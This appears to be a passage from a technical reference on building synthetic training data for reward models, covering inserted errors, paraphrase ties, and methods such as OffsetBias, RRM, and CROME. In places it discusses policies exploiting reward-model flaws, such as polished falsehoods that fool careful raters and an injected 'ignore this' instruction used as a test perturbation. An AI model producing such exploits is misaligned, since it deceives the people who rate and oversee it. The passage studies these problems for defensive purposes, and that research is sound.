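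In one study, researchers used synthetic preference pairs to train a judge, a language model that explains its reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. They started with 20,582 prompts from real users. For each pair, they sampled up to 15 judgments and kept one that chose the answer labeled as better. They fine-tuned the judge on these judgments, then repeated the process with the improved judge. After five rounds, the RewardBench score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct had risen from 75.4 to 88.3 without any human preference labels. Training on bad answers made by answering an altered version of the question gave a score of 83.8, compared with 80.7 when the bad answers were requested directly.

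*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) combines altered questions with inserted errors. In 3,062 pairs, the rejected answer was GPT-4's response to an altered question, while the chosen answer to the original question came from a weaker model or an existing dataset, so the wrong answer was often better written. For another 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a specified fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. GPT-4 checked that these answers were wrong, and the researchers then dropped pairs that two other models both judged correctly. Together, the filters removed about 60% of the generated pairs.

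Adding this data to the training of the reward model FsfairX raised its RewardBench score from 85.8 to 89.8. The score on harder chat prompts rose from 65.1 to 80.7, while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 97.2. Accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 58.3%, on a test of only 24 items that checks whether the model scores familiar facts above an answer that follows the instruction.

The large gains on harder chat prompts need some caution because most of those prompts come from LLMBar, which includes answers to altered questions. Both *Self-Taught Evaluators* and *OffsetBias* therefore trained on data made much like part of the test. Park and colleagues trained judges with each method left out. Without the altered questions, accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2% but hardly changed on two other benchmarks. Without the inserted faults, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on all three,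 which suggests that the faults taught something more general.

They also warn that their data could create the opposite bias, and GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers.

### Typed errors for step-level models

Developers can control the mix of errors by specifying the type of each one. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) uses six types: contradicting the question, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, miscalculating, misstating a fact and inventing a fact. A language model first checks whether a step can contain the chosen type of error, since a purely arithmetic step has no real-world fact to misstate. Llama-3-70B then writes a faulty version of the step. This turned 700 annotated solutions from each of two mathematics datasets into 12,000 training examples per dataset.

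Li and colleagues trained one reward model for each error type and combined their scores to choose the best of 64 solutions. On the MATH dataset, the combined models reached 58% accuracy. Taking the most common answer gave 48%, and a process reward model trained on the original 700 annotated solutions gave 53%. A single model trained on the 12,000 examples without distinguishing error types reached 54%, so having many more examples helped little by itself.

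The type labels alone did not help much either. A single model that predicted all six types also reached 54%. Li and colleagues think this is because each type was rare in the data, which encouraged the model to predict "no error". Another possibility is that much of the gain came from combining six models.

A more recent method makes the errors checkable by working in formal logic. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a proof checked by a program. They corrupt one step in a way that suits the rule it uses, then have the program recalculate the rest of the proof as if the corrupted step were true. A language model translates both versions into ordinary prose with the same names and background, so that they differ mainly in their reasoning.

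Reward models trained on these proofs chose better solutions to logic problems. With eight candidates per problem, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The best existing specialised models reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the gains over them were smaller.

Much larger models also struggled to locate the inserted errors. On 100 of the synthetic solutions, GPT-5 labelled 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of solutions.

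### Letting the inserter learn

A fixed list of error types does not adapt as the reward model improves. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two copies of a language model against each other. One copy, the inserter, turns a correct step into a wrong one, and the other acts as a critic. If the critic misses a real error, the inserter gets a reward of +1 and the critic −1. If the critic catches it, the rewards are reversed.

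To confirm that an error is real, another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The error counts only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do. This excludes mistakes that the model can recover from, though a critic should catch those too.

The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, where people have marked mistakes in solutions written by language models, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. This is good evidence that training on inserted errors can help a critic find natural ones. The inserter may have produced unusually realistic errors, because it first learned from real, human-labelled pairs of correct and incorrect steps.

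### Insertions that leave the answer correct

An attempt to insert an error can leave the response correct without anyone noticing. For example, if an editor changes "about 93 °C" to "about 199 °F", the answer is still right. Labelling the edited response as rejected would teach the reward model to penalise Fahrenheit.

Sometimes the editor changes nothing. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that early versions of its bug-inserting model often returned the program unmodified. Asking the model for only the changed lines worked better than asking for the full program. An unmodified copy is harmful for a step-level model, because a correct step is labeled as wrong, but it does no harm in a preference pair, because both responses have the same features and their difference vector is zero.

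Formal logic allows a more reliable check. Suppose an editor changes the conclusion "Ana rises early" to "Ana cycles to work". If the earlier statements also imply that Ana cycles to work, the conclusion is still valid. Chi and Wang use a theorem prover to find and discard such cases. For code, developers can run tests, although a program may pass its tests and still contain the inserted bug.

Without such tools, developers often depend on a language model's judgment, which can be a weak filter. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues discard a pair if none of 15 sampled judgments agrees with its label. If the label is wrong and the judge agrees with it only 10% of the time, there is still a 79% chance that at least one of 15 independent judgments agrees, and the judge would then train on an argument for the wrong answer. Requiring a majority to agree would remove most such pairs,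 but also correctly labelled pairs that the judge usually gets wrong.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

A reward model has to catch the mistakes the policy makes, which may differ from those an editor inserts. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small language models to solve four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

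They then gave the trained models solutions that stopped just after an error. Some of these errors came from the inserter, and the rest came from a copy of the same base model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

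Even in the last case, the share of errors that the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%.

Unrealistic errors do not explain this result, at least for multiplication. Wu and colleagues modelled the inserted errors on mistakes they had seen. They took 100 faulty solutions from each model and drew 10,000 samples from the inserter at the point where each error occurred. The samples included the exact mistake in 95 to 99% of cases.

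A likely explanation is that natural errors occur at the steps a model finds difficult, while the inserter chose steps at random. A model that can do the calculation can recognise an inserted error by comparing the result with its own, but this doesn't work if it would make the same mistake. Inserted errors therefore need to be realistic and to occur at steps the model finds difficult.

These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were learning to correct their own work, whereas a reward model judges another model's work. But a reward model can miss the same errors as the policy if both come from the same base model, as they did for CriticGPT. Using a different base model might avoid this, though Malik and colleagues found that reward models often work poorly in reinforcement learning when their base model differs from the policy's.

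Other comparisons are more encouraging. Li and colleagues tested their typed reward models on mistakes that five experts had marked in ChatGPT's solutions. For steps that contradicted the question, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed errors and false alarms, was 0.49 on inserted errors and 0.53 on natural ones. Detection was mediocre on both but no worse on natural errors. ChatGPT came from a different model family than the reward models, which may have helped.

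CriticGPT's results were mixed. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Its reviews of code with natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's, unless OpenAI used a search procedure that produced longer reviews. But CriticGPT was better at finding natural bugs and avoiding false reports than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computation.

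The natural bugs in that study were also a selective sample, because human raters had already caught them. They were easier to find and less severe than the inserted bugs. A critic's performance on them may be weak evidence of how well it finds the natural bugs that people miss.

### Using the policy's own wrong answers

Where a program can check the answer, a developer can avoid the mismatch by sampling several answers from the policy and pairing a correct one with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, using grade-school mathematics problems and answers from an existing language model. A judge trained on these pairs scored 83.0 on the reasoning section of RewardBench, compared with 81.6 for one trained on altered questions. Its overall score was lower (79.3 compared with 83.5) because altered questions helped much more on the harder chat prompts.

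For code, accidental errors may also be better training data than deliberate ones. *BugPilot* (2025) has AI agents add features to existing software and keeps the bugs they introduce by accident. Bug-fixing agents trained on these bugs performed 2% better than agents trained on deliberately inserted bugs, with half as many training examples. These agents repair bugs rather than score responses, so the result applies only indirectly to reward models.

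Natural mistakes have disadvantages too. Two separately written solutions differ in more than correctness, although choosing solutions of similar length would remove one difference. Checking only the final answer doesn't show where a mistake occurred, and it lets through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) recover some of the missing detail by labelling the errors in existing solutions by type. They labelled about 400,000 examples, drawn from human-annotated solutions and a Mistral model's solutions. Their reward model scored 67.7 on PRMBench, a test of step-level reward models, compared with 65.5 for the previous best.

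Some natural errors are too hard for this to help. McAleese and colleagues collected ChatGPT's passing and failing solutions to difficult programming problems and asked contractors to pick the one that passed. Reviews by an early critic did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug.

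Programs cannot check advice or long factual explanations, so developers may have to train mainly on inserted errors for these tasks. They can still have people mark mistakes in a few hundred of the policy's own answers and keep those for testing, to find out whether performance is poor on the policy's real mistakes despite a high score on inserted errors.

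## Rewrites that keep the meaning, labelled as ties

Inserted errors train a reward model to lower its score when an answer gets worse, but developers can also use paraphrases to train it to give the same score when only the wording changes. The developer rewrites a response, checks that it still means the same, and labels the two versions as equally good. The usual loss needs a small change because neither version is preferred.

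### The tie loss

Let Δ be the score of the original minus the score of the rewrite. The ordinary loss is −log σ(Δ) if the original wins and −log σ(−Δ) if the rewrite wins. Counting each outcome half the time gives

L(Δ) = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The product σ(Δ)·σ(−Δ) equals 1/(4 cosh²(Δ/2)), so the loss simplifies to log(2 cosh(Δ/2)). The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is smallest at zero and rises equally on both sides, so the loss is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Its slope is ½·tanh(Δ/2), the same as the push on the weights for ties in the two-feature model.

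A simpler option is to penalise the squared difference between the scores. Near zero, the tie loss is about log 2 + Δ²/8, so a squared penalty of Δ²/8 behaves almost identically for small gaps. For large gaps the two differ a lot:

| Score gap Δ | Tie loss above its minimum | Push from the tie loss | Squared penalty Δ²/8 | Push from the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
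| 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.48 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 3.31 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 2.00 |

The choice of loss matters when a rewrite changes the meaning by mistake. If a paraphrase turns 93 °C into 97 °C, a good reward model will score it much lower, and the tie label then trains the model to close a gap that should be there. At a gap of 8, the squared penalty pushes the scores together four times as hard as the tie loss. The tie loss is therefore also slower to correct a large gap that is a mistake. However, it is easier to use, because a developer can add the tie as an ordinary pair with a randomly chosen winner and leave the training code unchanged.

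### How harmless rewording changes the ranking

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models need this kind of training. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench's prompts and responses and checked whether the models still scored the chosen response higher.

Some transformations use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding "and true is true" five times. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases by Llama-3-70B, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A third group applies only to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program. The researchers mainly looked at rankings because a transformation can make both responses slightly worse without changing which is better.

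They tested seven leading reward models that output a score and three language models that pick the better of two responses. Accuracy fell for both types and at all sizes, often to below 50% under the more adversarial transformations, and substantially under natural ones too. The most accurate of the seven scoring models lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected one always puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%, so part of the original score came from recognising the format.

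Some transformations are less clearly harmless. One deletes a random word, which could be "not". Another puts the chosen response into the prompt and tells the model to ignore it, which is closer to an attack than to a rewording. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the natural transformations do not always preserve meaning, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect real changes in the responses.

### What training on paraphrases recovered

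For training, Wu and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses in open-ended conversations. Their reward model predicts ratings instead of comparing pairs, so they used a squared penalty:

loss = (r(y) − s)² + 10·(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

Here y is a response, s its rating and ỹ a paraphrase by Llama-3-70B. For comparison, they trained another model that treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating, without the penalty. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, followed by accuracy on the transformed ones:

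| Section | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty on score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the transformed pairs in both chat sections. In harder chat, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the transformed pairs but fell by 4.2 on the originals, so more than half of the apparent gain in robustness came from doing worse on the originals. In safety, accuracy fell on both sets of pairs.

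Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the transformed pairs is the better measure of quality, because models may have overfitted to RewardBench. The results from swapping answer formats support this for mathematics. Overfitting does not explain the safety result, which they think may be due to the lack of safety examples in HelpSteer2.

Surprisingly, the training did little to reduce the drop from paraphrasing in two of the four sections. In harder chat, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's score by 6.6 points and the penalised model's by 6.4. In reasoning, the drop grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points. The average drop under the other transformations shrank much more, from 17.1 to 8.9 points in harder chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 in reasoning.

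Wu and colleagues emphasise this transfer to other transformations, which is valuable because nobody can list every possible rewording. But if the model had learned to treat paraphrases as equivalent, it should have improved on them too. Perhaps the remaining errors come from paraphrases that changed which response was better, which could easily happen in harder chat, where the differences between responses are subtle. Or perhaps the penalty made the scores less sensitive to all changes, including some that matter.

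The scores were still useful for choosing responses. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. They also fine-tuned a policy on responses selected this way. A Llama-3-70B judge preferred the penalised reward model's results to the standard one's in up to 59% of cases. A model that had lost most of its ability to judge quality would have done worse than the standard one. Neither test optimises against a reward model as strongly as reinforcement learning does.

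### What ties do to the weights

The analysis by Moya and colleagues also shows how ties affect the two routes to a spurious weight described earlier. It covers any number of features, but two are enough to show the idea. Let q and l be the differences in quality and length between the preferred and the rejected response, and let E stand for an average over all pairs. If score gaps are small, training settles on a length weight of

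b = 2·(E[q²]·E[l] − E[ql]·E[q]) / (E[q²]·E[l²] − E[ql]²)

The first term in the brackets is the direct route: if preferred responses are longer on average, E[l] is positive and raises b.

The second term is the indirect route, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. It can give length a weight even when E[l] is zero. For example, if longer responses tend to be better, but preferred responses are on average no longer than rejected ones, the model can only fit both facts by penalising length, so b becomes negative.

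The two terms can also cancel if preferred responses are longer only because they are better and the model can measure quality exactly. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so developers can't rely on the terms cancelling.

A tie with a randomly chosen winner has no average difference in length and no difference in quality. It therefore adds only to E[l²], which appears in the denominator. To see the effect, take natural pairs with E[q] = 0.2, E[l] = 0, E[q²] = E[l²] = 1 and E[ql] = 0.5, a case of pure leakage:

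| Training data | Quality weight a | Length weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs only | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| As many ties, with the same mean squared length difference | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| As many ties, with five times that difference | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Natural pairs, with length hidden from the model | 0.40 | – |

The quality weight also falls, towards 0.40, the value it would have had if the model had been trained without length as a feature. Moya and colleagues found the same effect in simulated data with ten features. As they added ties, the distance between the quality weights and this length-free solution shrank by about 80%, while the overall size of the quality weights changed much less.

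Their proof that ties reduce spurious weights assumes small score gaps, tied responses of exactly equal quality, and a technical condition that excludes tie designs that would strengthen the spurious signal. The theory no longer strictly applied to a neural network whose inputs mixed quality and spurious features, but ties still helped. They raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the researchers reversed the spurious correlation. Ties made little visible difference when training data were scarce, because ordinary estimation error then dominated.

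In the hotel experiment described earlier, ties made up 70% of the training data, a share that Moya and colleagues had not tuned. When ties are so much of the data, it helps to know which ones affect the results.

### Choosing ties by their score gap

*Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, keeps only the ties with the largest score gaps. To find them, the developer trains a model on natural pairs alone and uses it to score both responses in every candidate tie. The developer then adds the selected ties to the natural pairs for a fresh round of training.

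Moya and colleagues show that, if the differences between tied responses follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). So a tie with a gap of 2 should help about twelve times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. The larger gap produces a larger training update and also suggests that the responses differ in a feature the model overvalues.

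The method evaluates each tie in both orientations, once with each response as the winner, so the order of the responses does not affect the ranking. For training, it picks one orientation at random. Any single tie then pushes the model in an arbitrary direction, but over many ties these pushes cancel and only the pull towards equal scores remains.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained with DPO. One task used hotels again, with seven irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size. To make a tie, they copied these details from another hotel into the preferred hotel's profile and left its price, distance and star rating unchanged. In the other task, the model learned to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, but the researchers had added more blue diamond emojis to most of the safe ones. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy of it without the emojis.

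They then reversed the correlations. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model was right on 74.6% of hotel pairs and 59.3% of emoji pairs, compared with 92.1% and 68.4% with 500 selected ties. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

As with the planted phrase, a model that has overcorrected would also do well on this test. Moya and colleagues therefore added a test in which the spurious features are unrelated to quality, so that relying on them in either direction lowers accuracy. A linear model's accuracy on the added test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ones. Accuracy on the original distribution fell from 86.0% to 84.2% with all 500 ties, as expected when a model stops relying on a cue that did predict the labels.

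Selection by score gap tends to keep mislabelled pairs, as does the filter that Srivastava and colleagues use on edited pairs, so the developer should check the pairs before selecting. The researchers could not have seen this problem in these experiments, because they built every tie to be exactly equal.

### Edits that flag suspect pairs

The method in *DynaCF*, from June 2026, uses harmless edits without labelling them as ties. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues give a natural pair less weight if stripping formatting and filler from the chosen response changes its lead over the rejected one:

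weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The sensitivity s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for every edited version that falls behind the rejected response. If a lead of 1.2 shrinks to 0.9, s is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its weight. If a lead of 0.8 turns into a deficit of 0.1, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, from 41.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on the easy pairs stayed at about 91%. The method corrected some of the bias, but the remaining 41-point gap between easy and hard pairs shows that the model still relied heavily on style. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%.

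A faulty edit does less harm when it is used to reweight a pair than when it is used to make a tie. If stripping the headings from a long answer makes it hard to follow, reweighting only reduces the pair's influence, whereas a tie would train the model to score the two versions equally. However, reweighting only weakens the existing evidence in favour of formatting. Ties between formatted and plain versions would add new pairs that count against it.

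### When the two versions are not equal

A tie label is correct only if the edit changes nothing important. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) stretches the term "semantic-preserving" to include appending "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to a correct answer about the Declaration of Independence. The date in the answer stays the same, but the warning gives a reader good reason to trust it less. The edit is a reasonable test of whether such phrases affect a reward model's score, but labelling the pair a tie would train the model to ignore false warnings.

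In the same work, GPT-4o repeatedly replaces the words that most affect a reward model's score until the model's preference flips. In one example, the user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The original reply begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", while the paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is nearly the same, but the breezier tone may be worse for somebody with a drinking problem. A search for rewrites that change the score will tend to find some that exploit a real flaw in the model and others that change something readers care about, so each rewrite needs checking before it is labelled a tie.

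Differences in clarity are harder to catch because the rewrite keeps every fact. The earlier paraphrase of the boiling-point answer puts the air pressure first and the temperature last, so a cook who only wants the temperature may find the original clearer. One such tie does little harm, but a rewriting model makes similar changes thousands of times. If it regularly fixes clumsy sentences, the ties will teach the reward model to score clumsy and clear sentences equally.

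Moya and colleagues also tested imperfect ties, in which the two responses differ in quality. These worked almost as well as exact ties when the variance of the quality differences was 0.1 and that of the spurious differences was 5. In the two-feature example, with the same variances and as many ties as natural pairs, the quality weight falls only from 0.42 to 0.38. It would fall to 0.20 if the quality differences in the ties were as large as those in natural pairs. Small quality differences are therefore tolerable as long as the spurious differences are much larger.

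In the extreme case, the reward model gives every response the same score, which minimizes the tie loss and satisfies every test of invariance. The natural pairs in the training mix counteract this, but too many ties, or too large a penalty, can still shrink score differences that matter. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves rankings and best-of-N selection unchanged, though it weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Uneven shrinking is worse because it changes rankings.

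A developer can detect flattening by comparing the score gaps for ties with those for pairs containing an inserted error. Suppose training reduces the average gap between paraphrases from 1.0 to 0.4. If the average gap between correct and corrupted answers also falls, from 2.0 to 0.8, the model has only rescaled its scores. If that gap stays near 2.0, the model now gives less weight to wording and still penalises errors.

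Ties can also lower performance in ordinary DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, saw this in machine translation and summarisation. They avoided the drop by replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with statistical models that give a tie its own probability, so tied pairs no longer have to be labelled as a win for one side.

Where a rewrite makes a small but consistent difference, the developer can change the target instead of discarding the pairs. If readers prefer the original to the paraphrase 60% of the time, a target of 0.6 puts the minimum of the loss at Δ = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Setting the target requires human judgements, but a few hundred for each kind of rewrite could be enough.

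Human judgements have limits too. A commenter on *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a LessWrong post about the tie-training paper, imagines a developer who can judge only how good a response looks after careful inspection. Ties chosen this way can reduce the reward for responses that fool only a hasty reader, but not for those that also fool a careful one, who would label a polished falsehood and the truth as equally good.

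Choosing what to rewrite also takes some knowledge of the likely exploits. Moya and colleagues suggest changing a spurious feature directly if the developer knows what it is, and rewriting for style, length or formatting if the developer only has suspicions. If there are no candidates, they suggest building ties across prompts, much as Srivastava and colleagues do when they attach two answers to an unrelated question.

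## Augmentation without a list of spurious features

Most of the edits described so far target a suspected spurious feature, such as padding or flattery. Two methods try to protect a reward model from spurious features that nobody has named. RRM reuses responses written for other prompts, and CROME edits only the features that make a response good.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (ICLR 2025) starts from a causal graph in which a prompt X and two responses, Y₁ and Y₂, give rise to two signals, S and A. S measures how much better one response serves the prompt, so it depends on all three texts. A covers features of the responses alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. C is the preference label. Developers want a graph with an arrow from S to C but none from A to C.

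Natural pairs are not always enough to tell whether that second arrow exists. If S and A rise and fall together, a reward model that uses A fits the labels as well as one that uses S, the same problem the two-feature model had with quality and length. Changing the prompt separates S from A. An answer about copper wiring keeps its length and neat formatting when it is paired with a question about boiling water, but it is no longer helpful.

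The researchers therefore shuffle the dataset twice, so that each natural pair gets two companion pairs from other prompts. That makes six responses, which can form 15 pairs under the original prompt:

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses written for this prompt | 1 | As annotated |
| One written for this prompt, one borrowed | 8 | The one written for this prompt wins |
| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

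In the eight mixed pairs, each borrowed response loses once to the annotators' favourite and once to the response they rejected. The winners and losers therefore come from the same mix of responses, so any feature of the text alone is about equally common in both groups. If the longer response wins 60% of natural pairs, it wins only about 51% of the nine pairs that have a winner.

Most of the new pairs are easy, since few reward models would prefer a response about copper wiring when the question is about boiling water. The researchers started with 700,000 natural pairs, had an ordinary reward model score a random half of the new ones, and kept those where its prediction missed the target by at least 0.2. About a third passed, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs. In this set, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter probably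 caused this, because a model that favours longer responses makes its mistakes on pairs where the shorter one is better.

The paper argues that training on these data removes the arrow from A to C. The proof shows only that the new labels do not depend on A, not what a neural network learns from them. Suppose a reward model scores every off-topic response 0 and gives every on-topic response a positive score that rises with both quality and length. It would rank all 14 new pairs correctly and still favour the longer of two equally good on-topic responses.

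### Results for RRM

On RewardBench, average accuracy for a model built on Gemma-2-9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the harder chat section, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. That section includes answers written for altered questions, and these answers resemble the borrowed responses. Accuracy also rose on safety, from 78.5% to 83.9%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

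They then used the reward models to select or train policies and tested those on AlpacaEval:

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
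| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

The plain win rates are the more convincing evidence, because AlpacaEval's judge favours long answers and RRM's policies still won slightly more often with much shorter ones. The ties contributed almost nothing. Without them, the policy did slightly better on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10 (8.44 against 8.31).

In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. They then added it at random to responses from Gemma-2-9B and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. A repeat with bold type and an emoji gave a similar result. RRM was trained without a list of features to ignore, although the features tested were all simple additions to the text.

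*RRM* acknowledges that the labelling rules can also be wrong. Suppose a user asks how to plan a kidnapping, and annotators preferred a refusal to instructions. If the shuffle pairs those instructions with a refusal borrowed from another harmful prompt, the rules label the instructions as better because they were written for this prompt. The rules also label two borrowed answers as a tie, which is doubtful when one is safe and the other dangerous. *RRM* proposes screening such pairs with a separate safety model but does not test this.

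### Editing only the quality features

CROME, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, uses a list of quality features rather than spurious ones. Gemini generates five such quality features for each prompt, then worsens the chosen response and improves the rejected one, changing one feature at a time.

In one example, the user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as quality features. Format is included because the user asked for a table, whereas using a fixed list of spurious features might have trained the reward model to ignore it. Gemini reduces accuracy by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", reduces completeness by emptying the table's description column, and spoils the format by running the cells together as prose.

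Gemini also checks the edits, and nine of the ten in this example passed. The edits still separate the features only roughly. One that passed was meant to reduce clarity, but it did so by deleting the explanation of how the gases trap heat, which also makes the answer less complete.

The list also depends on the model that writes it. For 50 questions, the lists from Gemini and the smaller Gemma-3-27B shared about 3.6 of the five features on average. No edit targets a quality feature that the list omits, and if the list includes a spurious feature, the edits train the reward model to give higher scores to responses with that feature.

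### Ties that cover the side effects

Emptying the table makes the answer less complete and shorter. In the two-feature model, the difference vector is (1, 1), the same as for the natural pairs that left length in the reward. Srivastava and colleagues consider such side effects very hard to separate from the intended change.

To fix this, they reuse the same two answers with an unrelated question. If the user had asked about data cables, neither the full table nor the emptied one would help, so the pair is a tie. The answers now differ only in length, which gives the vector (0, 1) with a target of 0.5. When both weights are 1, the edited pair pushes the length weight up by 0.12 and the tie pushes it down by 0.23.

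The tie also covers side effects that nobody noticed, such as a change of tone or a word that Gemini overuses, because it contains the same two texts. A paraphrase tie covers only the changes that the paraphrasing made. Srivastava and colleagues also build unrelated-question ties from natural pairs, to cover spurious differences that did not come from editing.

These ties leave the same gap as RRM's pairs. In Srivastava and colleagues' example, the ties train a reward model to value bullet points only when the answer fits the question, so bullet points can still raise the score of a relevant answer. This can't happen in the linear model, which gives length the same weight whatever the question, but a neural network can give length a different weight in relevant answers.

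The ICLR version of the paper describes about ten of these candidate ties for each natural pair, instead of the one in the June 2025 version. After filtering, the final training set is about the same size in both versions.

### A theorem about ideal edits

The June 2025 version also contains a theorem meant to show why a developer need not know the spurious features. It assumes k quality features and ℓ spurious ones, each present or absent. The true reward depends only on the quality features and their pairwise products. The learned reward may use all the features and their products. Each of m edits flips one randomly chosen quality feature and keeps the others fixed.

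Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds the error in the learned coefficients:

‖θ − θ̂‖₂ ≤ c · ‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m))

Here θ holds the true coefficients, θ̂ the learned ones, and θ_rest the true coefficients that remain after removing the largest few. The constant c is about 5.7 in the proof. The number of spurious features appears only inside the logarithm, so with 100 quality features, going from a thousand spurious features to a million roughly doubles the number of edits needed to keep the last term the same size.

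The proof relies on the fact that, as described earlier, features an edit leaves unchanged cancel out of the comparison. A product of a quality feature and a spurious one can change only when the edit flips the quality feature. With many quality features, any two products rarely change together, so the method can separate their effects.

The assumptions are far from what CROME does:

- **Side effects.** The theorem requires that spurious features never depend on quality features. Srivastava and colleagues themselves give the example of length changing with clarity, and they introduced the ties because of such changes. The theorem therefore covers only the case in which the edits have no side effects for the ties to correct.
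- **Ideal edits.** They call ideal counterfactual text "intractable" and use a language model's approximations.
- **Training.** The theorem fits exact differences in true reward, using edited pairs alone, and picks the solution with the smallest total coefficients. CROME trains on preference labels and keeps the natural pairs, which can put length back into the reward.
- **Number of features.** The proof removes fewer than k/80 coefficients from θ_rest, so it needs more than 80 quality features to remove even one. CROME uses five. With k = 5, the bound is at least 4.5 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, and a model that set every coefficient to zero would have a smaller error than that.

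The ICLR version drops the theorem. It calls the causal model "conceptual" and lists formal guarantees as future work, so the support for CROME comes from its experiments.

### Gains and losses by category

Srivastava and colleagues trained CROME and RRM on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. They tested two designs. A scoring model gives each response a number, as in the rest of this reference, while a pairwise model reads both responses together and picks one. The table shows CROME's RewardBench accuracy minus RRM's, in percentage points:

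| Base model and design | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +5.3 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scoring | +2.0 | −0.9 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
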